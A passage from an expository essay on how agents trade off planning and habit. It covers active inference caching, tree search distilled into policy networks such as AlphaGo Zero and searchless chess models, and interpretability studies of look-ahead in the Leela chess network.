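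The agent starts planning again when it is uncertain which state it is in. Each saved probability belongs to a particular state, so an uncertain agent has to average over several of these probabilities. The average falls below 0.9, and the agent runs the full routine again. This is a clear example of what the capacity reading requires, because nobody has to rebuild or retrain the agent.

Under active inference, an agent could also keep its ability to plan but stop using it. Maisto and colleagues speculate that the most stubborn habits in overtrained animals come from a failure to monitor the situation. An animal that has spent months in an unchanging cage may come to treat change as so unlikely that it ignores the signs of it. Its planner could still work perfectly, in which case its ability to compare alternatives would be blocked rather than absent, in the terms used earlier.

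The versions of the cache also differ in how they respond to a change in the situation. Maisto and colleagues imagine someone who uses the same coffee machine every morning and one day hears that it is broken. With the cache at action selection, she goes to the machine anyway, because she acts on yesterday's situation. With the other two versions, she takes account of the current situation first and is less likely to make this mistake.

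The agent can detect a change in the world within a few trials, but it may never detect a change in its own preferences. Maisto and colleagues state that caching works only if preferences are fixed. (It also requires that the agent knows how its actions change the world, that it visits each state exactly once, and that one of its existing plans is good enough to become the habit.) In their simulations they moved the food but never made it worthless. If they had made it worthless without moving it, the agent would still have found it where it expected. It would have remained confident about its situation, and with the cache at action selection, nothing would have prompted it to evaluate its plans again.

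Repetition alone is poor evidence that an agent is using a cache. As a planning agent becomes more certain about its surroundings, its G scores settle, its sensitivity to them rises, and it has less reason to explore. It ends up choosing the same plan every time, even though it recomputes the choice each time. Maisto and colleagues therefore warn that reduced variability doesn't necessarily imply a habit.

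### A network trained beside a tree search

A cache with an entry for every state works in a maze with ten locations, but not for an agent that observes through a camera and almost never receives the same image twice. In *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) replaced the cache with a neural network.

The agent learns a model of its environment and plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates one sequence of actions and states at a time and stores the results in a branching tree. After each simulation, the agent estimates G for the newly explored part and uses it to update the branches that led there. When the search ends, the agent picks an action with probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

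Fountas and colleagues pair the planner with what they call a habitual network, which takes the current state and gives a probability for each action in a single pass. During learning, they train it to reproduce the last action the agent took based on the planner's output. This is amortization in the sense introduced earlier, and the network needs much less computation than the planner. On one of their tasks, producing the performance curves took about four days per agent with the full planner and ten hours with the habitual network.

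When the habitual network chooses alone, the agent simulates nothing. Yet the network also takes part in the planning. When the search decides which action to simulate next, it gives each action a bonus of

$$c\cdot\frac{Q(a\mid s)}{1+N(a,s)}$$

where Q is the probability that the habitual network assigns to the action, N is the number of times the search has already tried it from that state, and c is a constant. If the network gives one action a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1, the first starts with six times the bonus. After five simulations its bonus has shrunk to the level of the untried alternative. In states that are new to the search, the network's probabilities determine the simulated action directly.

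This makes habit and simulation less opposed. The agent in Fountas and colleagues' study can simulate and compare alternatives, but its habits largely determine which ones it simulates. If the network gives an action a probability close to zero, the agent may never simulate it. People seem to plan like this too. Someone thinking about how to get to work tomorrow may compare the bus with the train at some length without considering a form of transport they never use.

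Fountas and colleagues also let the planner stop searching early if the leading action's share of the simulations exceeds an even split by more than a set threshold. With four actions, an even split is 25%, so a threshold of 0.5 would end the search once one action had more than 75%. In a task where the agent sorted shapes using four possible movements, it performed best at a threshold of about 0.8. Taken literally, the rule can never end the search early at that setting, because the lead over an even split can't exceed 0.75, so the agent did best when it used its whole search budget. In a three-dimensional environment with some objects to approach and others to avoid, the best threshold was about 0.1. The useful amount of simulation evidently depends on the task.

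This agent meets the capacity condition while its planner is attached, and its habits meet the history condition because the agent itself did the searching that trained them. The content condition is harder to judge, because training only requires the habitual network to produce the right action, whether or not it represents where the actions lead. Fountas and colleagues leave changes in the agent's objective to future work, so their results don't show how the habitual network would respond to devaluation.

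### When to start planning again

An agent with both a planner and a habit needs a way to decide which to use. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that an animal should search for a better option only when the expected gain outweighs the effort of searching. Maisto and colleagues give a simple numerical version of this comparison. If the habit is two-thirds as complex as the planner, it is the better choice whenever it is more than 67% as accurate. But an agent can't know exactly what it would gain from simulating until it has simulated, so it needs an easily computed signal that simulation is likely to be worthwhile, such as the uncertainty that restarts planning in the cached agent.

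Hashash, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*, use surprise. Their agent, a simulated self-driving car, normally follows a policy that it learned from reward. When its observations become too improbable under its model, it simulates alternative courses of action and combines the results with the policy:

$$P(a\mid s)\;\propto\;h(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(-\gamma\,\theta\,Q(a,s)\big)$$

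Here h is the habitual policy, Q is the surprise that the agent expects to follow from an action, and θ is its current surprise on a scale from 0 to 1. (Hashash and colleagues write the policy as π, which here stands for a plan.) The formula closely resembles the one that kept the commuter on the bridge, since both multiply a habit by an exponential that penalises bad prospects. The important difference is that the simulated scores are always included in the commuter's formula, whereas in this one they have no effect when θ is zero. When θ is below a threshold of 0.2, the agent doesn't calculate them at all.

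Hashash and colleagues trained the car over 6,000 episodes in which pedestrians crossed only when its light was red. They then tested it with a pedestrian who stepped out while the light was green. A car using only the learned policy accelerated into the crossing and succeeded in 3% of test episodes. A car that planned with a model at every step, but had no surprise signal, succeeded in 5%. The car that combined the learned policy with planning succeeded every time. In the run they describe, θ rose to 0.29 when the pedestrian appeared, and the car stopped and waited. When the road cleared, θ fell to 0.19 and the habitual policy took over again. The car needed to plan on about 63% of the steps. The test world had only 64 states and one kind of emergency, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the car would handle real traffic, but the experiment does show a working agent that switches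 its simulation on and off by itself.

The car then faced the same situation across 50 episodes and learned from what it had done. The probability that its habitual policy would slow the car rose from 0.3 to 0.92, and the jaywalker's appearance became so unsurprising that it no longer triggered planning. The car stopped simulating for the same reason the microbe did on bright mornings.

Surprise, like the cached agent's uncertainty, does not reflect a change in goals. In the simulation, it depends on how improbable the changes in the car's surroundings are. If the passengers decided they no longer wanted to go to the airport, the road would still look normal, and the habit would take them there.

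In the design that Hashash and colleagues describe, the world model runs on a server in a wireless network, which complicates the question of whose planning this is. The server detects the surprise, simulates the alternatives and sends the results to the car. Under the rule suggested earlier, only the car and the network together have the ability to plan, because the server starts the simulation. Hashash and colleagues say that the model could run on board without affecting their results. On the capacity reading, moving it there would turn a shallow car into a deep one without changing how it drives.

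### One hierarchy instead of two systems

So far the planner and the habit have been separate components that compete or take turns. *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* (Han, Tani and Doya, 2021) puts both into a single network. It controls a simulated robot in a maze with a reward in one of two corners, and the robot can't see which. Through reinforcement learning, the robot acquires a habit of visiting one corner and then the other. If it is shown the view from one corner as a goal, it adjusts its internal states until the views it predicts over the next eight steps lead to that goal, and then goes straight there. The same motor controller carries out both kinds of behaviour, so the planned routes also use the wall avoidance learned with the habit.

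This design is a problem for Friston and colleagues' claim that in active inference habits always grow out of goal-directed behaviour, which would mean that every habit meets the history condition. The robot's habit grew out of reward and exploration, with no earlier planning to copy. Its planning is also unusual, because it improves one imagined route step by step rather than listing several and comparing them. Whether this planning meets the process condition depends on whether successive drafts of one route count as alternatives. Han and colleagues also had to tell the robot which mode to use, and they leave open how it might switch by itself.

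Pezzulo and colleagues go further and reject the division into two systems, placing habit and planning on a continuum within one hierarchical model. Low levels connect cues to movements, with reflexes at the bottom. Higher levels predict further ahead, and the highest represent counterfactual future states and compare them with the agent's goals. Higher levels guide lower ones by sending them predictions and setting how much weight their prediction errors get. A habit forms when a low level becomes so precise that guidance from above hardly affects it.

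On this account, the overtrained rat may still register somewhere in its brain that the food is no longer worth having, but the information doesn't reach the level that controls lever pressing, or has too little weight there to stop it. This resembles the commuter who had worked out that the tunnel was better but took the bridge. Pezzulo and colleagues also suggest that a person can begin an action by habit and only then simulate its consequences, to check that they are what he wanted. They describe someone who starts to turn left at a crossroads, as he does every day, and then turns right because he isn't going to the office. The process reading doesn't deal well with this case, because the simulation comes too late to choose the action but early enough to cancel it.

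Pezzulo and colleagues also link the continuum to consciousness, with "abstract, prospective and conscious reasoning" at the top and unconscious control at the bottom. As an action becomes habitual, control of it moves toward the unconscious end. This claim is about the control of a particular action and doesn't imply that the person performing it becomes less conscious.

Their account doesn't settle whether a habit blocks the ability to compare alternatives or removes it. They say that the overtrained rat's higher levels can no longer turn down the precision of the lower ones, but that attention can increase the higher levels' influence. This suggests that the comparison is still available and only needs a stronger signal. Elsewhere, though, they describe habit formation as simplification. Once a habit predicts events accurately, an agent can reduce its free energy further only by making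 its model less complex, which they equate with removing the parameters that used to provide control from above. If those parameters are gone, attention has nothing to strengthen. The rat might still plan its route around the cage, but it would have to relearn what pressing the lever is for before it could weigh pressing it against leaving it alone.

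## How search is distilled into a policy network

Programs that play board games had already combined a fast network with a tree search before Fountas and colleagues did so in an active inference agent. The game programs do this on a much larger scale, and researchers have measured how much of a search the network learns.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced the method as expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. The "expert" is a tree search, which is strong but slow, and the "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move in a single pass. The apprentice is trained to imitate the expert's moves. Its suggestions then improve the expert's search by guiding which moves to explore first, and the expert's new moves become the next round of training data. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that the method combines the two because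 a search finds a strong move in one position without learning anything that carries over to others, while a network generalises.

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced the same year, applied a similar loop to the game of Go. It started from random play and used no human games. The loop works like this:

1. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win.
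2. A tree search simulates continuations, guided by the network's probabilities in much the same way as Fountas and colleagues' planner. The network also evaluates each new position that the search reaches.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search visited most.
4. After the game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's visit counts, and its estimates towards the actual result.
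5. The updated network guides the next searches.

AlphaGo Zero went on to beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion by 100 games to 0. Training carries out step 4 by minimising a loss:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a n_a \ln h_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, n is its share of the search's visits and h is the probability the network gave it. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

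### What the visit counts record

Suppose a position has three sensible moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search runs 100 simulations and spends 80 on A, 15 on B and 5 on C. The distance between the visit shares and the network's output is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that gave the forager's risk:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[n\,\|\,h] = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.3} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.1} \approx 0.09 \text{ nats}$$

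If training could adjust the scores behind these three probabilities directly, one gradient step of size one would change them to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the divergence would fall to 0.04 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). In a real network, the same weights produce the output for every position, so a step that improves the output for this position also changes it for others, and the result of one search can affect moves in positions that no search has examined.

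If the search had returned the same probabilities as the network, the divergence would be zero and the network would have nothing to learn from the search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes this point about searches that use little compute, which may generate many training positions but little new information about which moves are good.

The target records each move's share of the search visits but leaves out the branches that led to it. Move B might have received only 15 visits because the search found that it loses a rook to a knight fork three moves later. In another position, B might have received 15 visits because it is safe but slower than A. The network's target for B is 0.15 in both cases. The game result also leaves out the fork, since it records only who won.

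Training a network to imitate the search therefore doesn't require it to represent any of the futures that the search compared, so it doesn't guarantee that the network meets the content condition. A network that reached 0.15 some other way would have the same loss. Detecting the fork might still be the easiest way to get the number right in an unfamiliar position, and interpretability researchers have looked inside such networks to find out whether they do this.

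### Planning as inference and the amortization gap

An active inference agent infers its actions, so distilling its planner replaces one method of inference with another. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, treats the two methods as iterative and amortised inference. Iterative inference starts with a provisional distribution over actions in the current state and refines it until it stops improving, then starts again in the next state. Tree search works roughly this way, since each simulation adjusts the distribution of visits. Amortised inference replaces this work with a single pass through a trained network. Mazzaglia and colleagues apply the same idea to perception, using a network to estimate the hidden state from an observation.

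Amortized inference usually gives a somewhat worse answer, because one set of weights has to serve every state. The amortization gap is the difference:

$$\text{gap}(s) = L(h_\phi, s) - \min_{h} L(h, s)$$

L is whatever loss the inference is meant to minimise, and h_φ is the distribution the network gives in state s. The second term is the lowest loss iterative inference could reach in that state. The gap is never negative, and it can be tiny in familiar states and large in unusual ones.

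The gap is relative to ideal iterative inference, but a real search stops early and makes errors of its own. A network that copied a poor search perfectly would still choose poor moves. In AlphaGo Zero's loop, whenever the network catches up with the search, the next search starts from the better network and usually improves on it again.

### How much strength survives without search

AlphaGo Zero's network learned its moves from the visit counts of the program's search, yet it played much worse without that search. In DeepMind's tests, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program had 5,185. A lead of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one. Taken literally, a lead of 2,130 means the network would score about one point in every 200,000 games against the full program.

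Ruoss and colleagues made similar comparisons in chess. These are tournament ratings:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A value network evaluates positions, so it can choose a move by comparing the positions that the legal moves lead to. This one-move-deep search recovers part of the lost strength. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that even a search this shallow beat plain policy networks.

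Ruoss and colleagues used much more search to train their own network. They took about 530 million positions from their 10 million games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, equivalent to about 24 years on a single processor. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied the training data. Only about 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so the network can't have memorised the answers.

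In fast games on the website Lichess, the network was rated 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans often resign lost positions where programs would keep playing, that the two pools of players may be calibrated differently, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think that "grandmaster" overstates the evidence for networks of this kind and prefer "master", partly because nobody has tested such networks in games with long time limits.

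The network lost some abilities along with the search. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for moves that would cause this immediately, but the network still can't plan to avoid being forced into a repetition later.

The network could also fail to win from a winning position. Ruoss and colleagues labeled every forced checkmate in the training data as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the network did not learn to prefer shorter mates. It might start one winning line, switch to another on the next move, and eventually lose the win. Because it had learned only that the position was won, it had no line to follow from one move to the next, as a player that searches could.

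Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by using Stockfish's search. When the network rated all its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The "searchless" player therefore used a search engine in some of its games, but only once it was practically certain to win.

### Searchless play in 2025 and 2026

The strongest searchless chess network that Miłosz and colleagues identify comes from Leela Chess Zero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the network, which represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns from the distribution of moves that Leela's search explored. Miłosz and colleagues rate it at about 2374 without search but warn that ratings depend heavily on the pool of opponents.

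They also tested the network on forced checkmates of different lengths. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move preserves the mate, so longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, but this doesn't explain the whole decline. After the correct first move of a mate in five, a mate in four remains, and the network solves 77% of those. If the remaining mates are about as hard as others of the same length, the network must miss the first move about a quarter of the time to end up at 58%. By the same calculation, it misses the first move of a mate in two only about 1% of the time.

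A search can continue until it reaches the mate, whereas the network does the same amount of computation for every position. Ruoss and colleagues had already found that adding layers helps only up to a point. With the parameter count held fixed, their networks solved 79.5% of the puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16, and 79.5% with 32.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that copying a search is also the wrong way to train a player that won't be able to search. One reason is that the training games came from a player that could search, so the network alone soon reaches positions unlike those it learned from. Another is that visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player without search, because the recommended move may be good only if the player can search again on the next turn. For example, a search might correctly recommend a sacrifice that wins if the next six moves are exact,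 but a network that can't find those moves would do better to play something quieter.

They therefore trained the network further on games it played against itself without any search. To keep it from settling on a single line of play, they penalised it for dropping moves that the original network had rated highly. Its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%, but its playing strength rose by at most about 17 Elo points. When they trained another copy only on puzzles, it solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, up from 93.9%, but lost about 260 Elo points in full games. A network's results on tactical puzzles, which much of the interpretability research also relies on, may therefore be a poor guide to how well it plays a whole game.

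In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, it ranked the right move second. A policy distilled from visit counts can thus preserve some of the search's range, since it keeps several weighted candidate moves. But as in the worked position, the training target does not include the consequences of those moves.

### Turning a robot's planner into a habit

*Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to simulated robots. The planner uses diffusion, a technique better known from image generators, to refine random noise over many steps into a trajectory of future states. This produces good results but is slow.

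Lu and colleagues train two networks together. One receives the current state and the action the planner chose, compresses them into a short code and learns to reconstruct the action from it. The other receives only the state and learns to predict the code. A divergence term like the one in the chess example pulls the second network's predictions towards the first network's codes. After training, the second network can run without the planner. A third network, the critic, learns to score actions from the planner's estimates of their value.

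When the habit runs, it generates about five candidate actions and takes the one that the critic scores highest. These are its average results on a laptop processor, next to those of the planner it learned from:

| Tasks | Planner's score | Habit's score | Planner's decisions per second | Habit's decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping | 83.5 | 89.2 | 7.5 | 1,329.7 |
| Kitchen tasks | 83.8 | 82.3 | 2.7 | 385.7 |
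| Mazes, four-legged robot | 83.2 | 80.3 | 0.7 | 908.3 |
| Mazes, simple point | 163.6 | 164.5 | 2.8 | 1,532.6 |

The habit is between about 140 and 1,300 times as fast as the planner and performs about as well on average. But it did much worse in one version of the largest maze for the four-legged robot, where it scored 65.2 and the planner scored 80.0. When Lu and colleagues removed the critic, the habit's score in that maze fell to 3.8, although it did slightly better without the critic in two of the other three mazes.

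The planner produces a whole imagined trajectory, but the habit is trained only on the chosen action and its estimated value, so the same information is lost as in the chess network. The habit still compares alternatives, which is easy to overlook because Lu and colleagues describe habitual behaviour as acting "without considering subsequent outcomes". But the critic gives each candidate action a single score without simulating where it would lead, so the habit, like Ruoss and colleagues' strongest network, meets only half of the process condition.

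### When the habit matches the planner exactly

Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, proved that a learned policy can in principle reproduce an active inference agent's choices exactly. They study agents whose world models predict a compressed representation of the next observation. The policy learns by minimising its average expected free energy, G, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In the notation used for the commuter, where γ is the agent's sensitivity to G, the loss is

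$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}_{h}[G] - \frac{1}{\gamma}H[h] = \frac{1}{\gamma}D_{\mathrm{KL}}[h\,\|\,h^{*}] - \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln Z$$

H is the entropy of the policy's choices, h* is the softmax distribution that a planning agent would compute from −γG, and Z is the total that the softmax divides by. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so the loss falls only when h moves closer to h*. At the minimum, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero, so the divergence term is the amortization gap for this loss.

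The forager from earlier scores staying put at 0.51 and moving at zero, so when it plans, it moves into the shade with probability 0.625. A policy that chose at random would have a loss of about −0.44, and the lowest possible loss is about −0.47. Training can remove this difference of 0.03 by raising the policy's probability of moving to 0.625. The policy would then make the forager's choice without computing either score.

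The proof is about the optimum and doesn't guarantee that a real network will reach it. Arnez and Gomez-Villa leave open whether networks have enough capacity, and they report no experiments. For the policy to match the true expected free energy, the world model has to satisfy some idealised assumptions, including that its representations follow an exact bell-shaped distribution in every direction. Current world models of this type also leave out the part of expected free energy that rewards plans for reaching a wide range of states.

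Even a policy that matched the planner perfectly would reproduce only its action probabilities. During training, the policy needs predictions of where actions lead, because G can't be calculated without them. Once trained, it can act in a single pass, whereas the planner may need thousands of model evaluations per step.

### Before the choice, during it, or both

Two agents that make the same choices can thus have run their simulations at different times. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built an agent that simulates at the moment of decision and stores no policy. At every step, it uses its learned model to predict the results of a plan and gradually adjusts the plan to lower the plan's expected free energy. By its tenth attempt at balancing a pole on a moving cart, it kept the pole upright 89% of the time. PETS, an older system,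 also plans afresh at every step by sampling many action sequences and taking the first action of the best one.

AlphaZero simulates during both training and play. Searches during training improve the network, which then makes searches during play more selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) credits this selectivity for AlphaZero's strength, since it evaluated fewer positions than its opponents but concentrated on the most promising lines. Better networks still help in the same way. Monroe and colleagues report that their design added over 100 Elo points to Leela, which later beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. In these programs the compiled policy is part of the planner. Without search, the same network could still play, but all of its simulation would have taken place during training.

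Some systems simulate only during training. Dreamer, as Nuijten and de Vries describe it, learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on trajectories generated by that model. When it acts, it uses the policy without further simulation. Ruoss and colleagues' network also belongs in this group, although another program did the simulating and Stockfish sometimes chose the moves at the end of won games.

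A policy can become strong without a history of search. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a network without any search for five months on seven graphics processors, and it reached roughly the level of the original AlphaGo. It learned from the results of complete games against itself and never tried out a move and then took it back. On the history reading, its depth depends on whether a practice game counts as a simulation, which is hard to decide for a program that only plays Go.

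Dreamer is a difficult case for the capacity reading. It still uses its world model when it acts, because the policy takes the model's internal states as its input. It therefore has what it needs to predict the results of different actions, but no routine for doing so before it chooses one. An engineer could add a simple planner without retraining anything. Under the earlier distinction between blocked and absent abilities, Dreamer's ability to plan is absent until someone adds that planner, even though the planner would be much smaller than the model Dreamer already has.

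## Whether a trained network looks ahead within a single pass

In the earlier chess example, the network was trained to give move B a value of 0.15, but the training target didn't include the knight fork behind that number. The network may have learned to work out the fork, or it may have learned a shortcut to the same number. Researchers can't tell which from its moves, so they have searched inside these networks for look-ahead, which means that a network represents future moves or states and uses them to choose its present move.

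Researchers have reported several different things as looking ahead. A network might represent how play will continue after the move it chooses. It might represent how play would continue after a move it rejects, such as the fork that follows move B. Or it might compare continuations and play move A because B leads to a worse outcome.

Representing only the chosen line isn't enough for counterfactual depth. A pianist who reads two bars ahead represents the future, but only the one in the score. The content reading requires at least two represented futures. Evidence about rejected lines, and about whether the network compares lines, therefore bears on it directly, while evidence about the chosen line can establish only one of those futures.

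### Probing and patching

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. To test whether a chess network represents its move after next, researchers run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations and train a probe to predict that move from them. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain the information in some form. A powerful probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers also train probes on the activations of a network with random weights, or on the raw board, and compare the results.

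A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the network on a position, then on a slightly altered copy, perhaps with one pawn missing. They repeat the first run but replace a single activation with its value from the altered copy. If the network gives the right move a much lower probability, that activation carried information the network used to choose the move. In a simpler variant, ablation, they set the activation to zero.

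### The move after next

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, which had learned from the searches of an earlier Leela network. The policy network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores on a given square.

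They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since a rule of thumb might be enough for those, and the ones the full network got wrong, since it might not represent the right continuation. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

In one chess position, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, it should have information stored on h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

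Across the puzzles, patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The only other squares with large effects were, as expected, the one that Jenner and colleagues had altered and the first move's destination. Patching even the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

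Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the choice of the current move. A transformer moves information between squares through components called attention heads, and one of Leela's 360 heads often linked the third move's destination square to that of the first move. This link is one number among about 1.5 million, and cutting it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

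Other heads each link a square to the squares that one type of piece (a knight, bishop or rook) could reach from it. In puzzles with longer continuations, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination. In the example, this would keep the network from representing what a rook on h4 attacks. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

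Starting from the first move's destination, a trained probe predicted the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

The choice of alterations makes it less likely that the network just recognises a tactical pattern on the present board in which h4 happens to be important. Each alteration changed the full network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so a simple pattern that both networks had learned wouldn't explain the results. The result about piece types is also hard to explain this way, because no rook stands on h4 yet. So there is good evidence that Leela looks ahead along its chosen line, at least in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether it compares different lines, so their results alone don't show that it meets the content condition.

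### Lines the network does not play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. Seven moves seems close to the limit, because patching the seventh move's square had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also carried information back from these later moves. It responded to the same arrangement of squares whether this came at moves one to three or three to five, which suggests a general mechanism rather than memorised combinations.

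Cruz then looked for rejected lines. From about four million puzzles, he selected the roughly 600 in which the network gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each and both moves led to a clear continuation. In these positions, patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other.

This is close to the test proposed earlier for the content reading. Disrupting information about where line B leads makes the network more likely to start line A. The effects were smaller than in single-line puzzles and varied between types of position. The groups Cruz analysed contained between 36 and 111 puzzles. He concedes that he can't tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

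The comparison between the lines may be very simple. Leela computes a score for each legal move from the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Anything that lowers B's score therefore raises A's probability, even if the two lines never interact before the softmax. A comparison this simple is still enough for the content reading.

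In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the computations for different moves stay mostly separate. They broke down the workings of a newer Leela network into simple features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each candidate move, they picked out the 100 features that most influenced its probability. In randomly chosen positions, the sets for the top two moves overlapped by only about 7%. Where the network clearly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but those for the other move by less than 2%.

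A rejected move therefore has its own chain of causes inside the network. It is harder to tell whether that chain represents a future, as one of Lin and colleagues' examples shows. White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move only 28.8%, and its top choice was a pawn capture at 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature for "defended by an enemy rook" onto h7, the probability of the queen's capture fell to 9.3%. It should fall, since Black could take the queen if a rook defended h7. But the network may represent which squares a rook defends, which is a fact about the present board, without representing the recapture.

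### When the winning line is represented but does not decide

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) provide stronger evidence about rejected lines in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which examines mistakes made by the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into a choice of move, as if the later layers added nothing. In some puzzles, a middle layer picked the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. With much the same selection criteria, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

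Sandmann and colleagues then repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important, and cutting the link from it to the first move's square again lowered the odds of the winning move. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues wanted to know why the network fails, but their result also matters for counterfactual depth, because the network represents a continuation of a move it doesn't play. This is rejected-line look-ahead in thousands of positions, compared with Cruz's few hundred.

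The network drops the winning line because its later layers favor safe play. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network makes a quiet move instead. The later layers put increasing weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this causes the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the opponent's threats counted for less. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved, so the caution sometimes helps.

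Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the winning move 93% of its visits on average. The training objective therefore doesn't explain these mistakes. The network seems to have learned a preference that suits ordinary games and applied it to positions where it is wrong.

Like the commuter who worked out that the tunnel was better and still took the bridge, the network can represent the winning line and still favour another move. Whether it then meets the content condition depends on what counts as basing a choice on a represented future. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the link between the two squares lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The represented line therefore had some influence, but a program that always plays the most probable move would have made the same mistake with or without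 the link.

For a single choice, the stricter requirement that the represented futures be able to change what the agent does seems right. Otherwise even a trace too weak to affect any action would count. By this standard, the network can be counterfactually deep when it solves one puzzle but not when it forgets the solution to the next, even though it represents the winning line in both. Calling the network counterfactually deep in general would then mean that such representations decide its choices reasonably often.

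Sandmann and colleagues also found that the network's value output, which estimates who will win, ranks these moves more accurately. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. But the network has to process each of those positions in a separate pass, so this result doesn't show what the network represents in the original pass.

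### Unusual positions and a fixed number of layers

All the direct evidence of look-ahead in Leela comes from unusual positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of the puzzles they started with. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects are weaker in the other 17%. Cruz's positions with two lines are rarer still, at about one in 7,000.

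Jenner and colleagues set out to show only that the network *can* look ahead, and they expressly don't claim that it does so in every position. Their selection of positions doesn't undermine that result, but it leaves open how often moves in typical positions depend on represented futures. Lin and colleagues used random positions to measure how separate the computations for different moves are, but those computations needn't be about the future. The content reading may therefore have a milder form of the process reading's flicker, with depth present in a sharp tactical position and absent from a quiet one.

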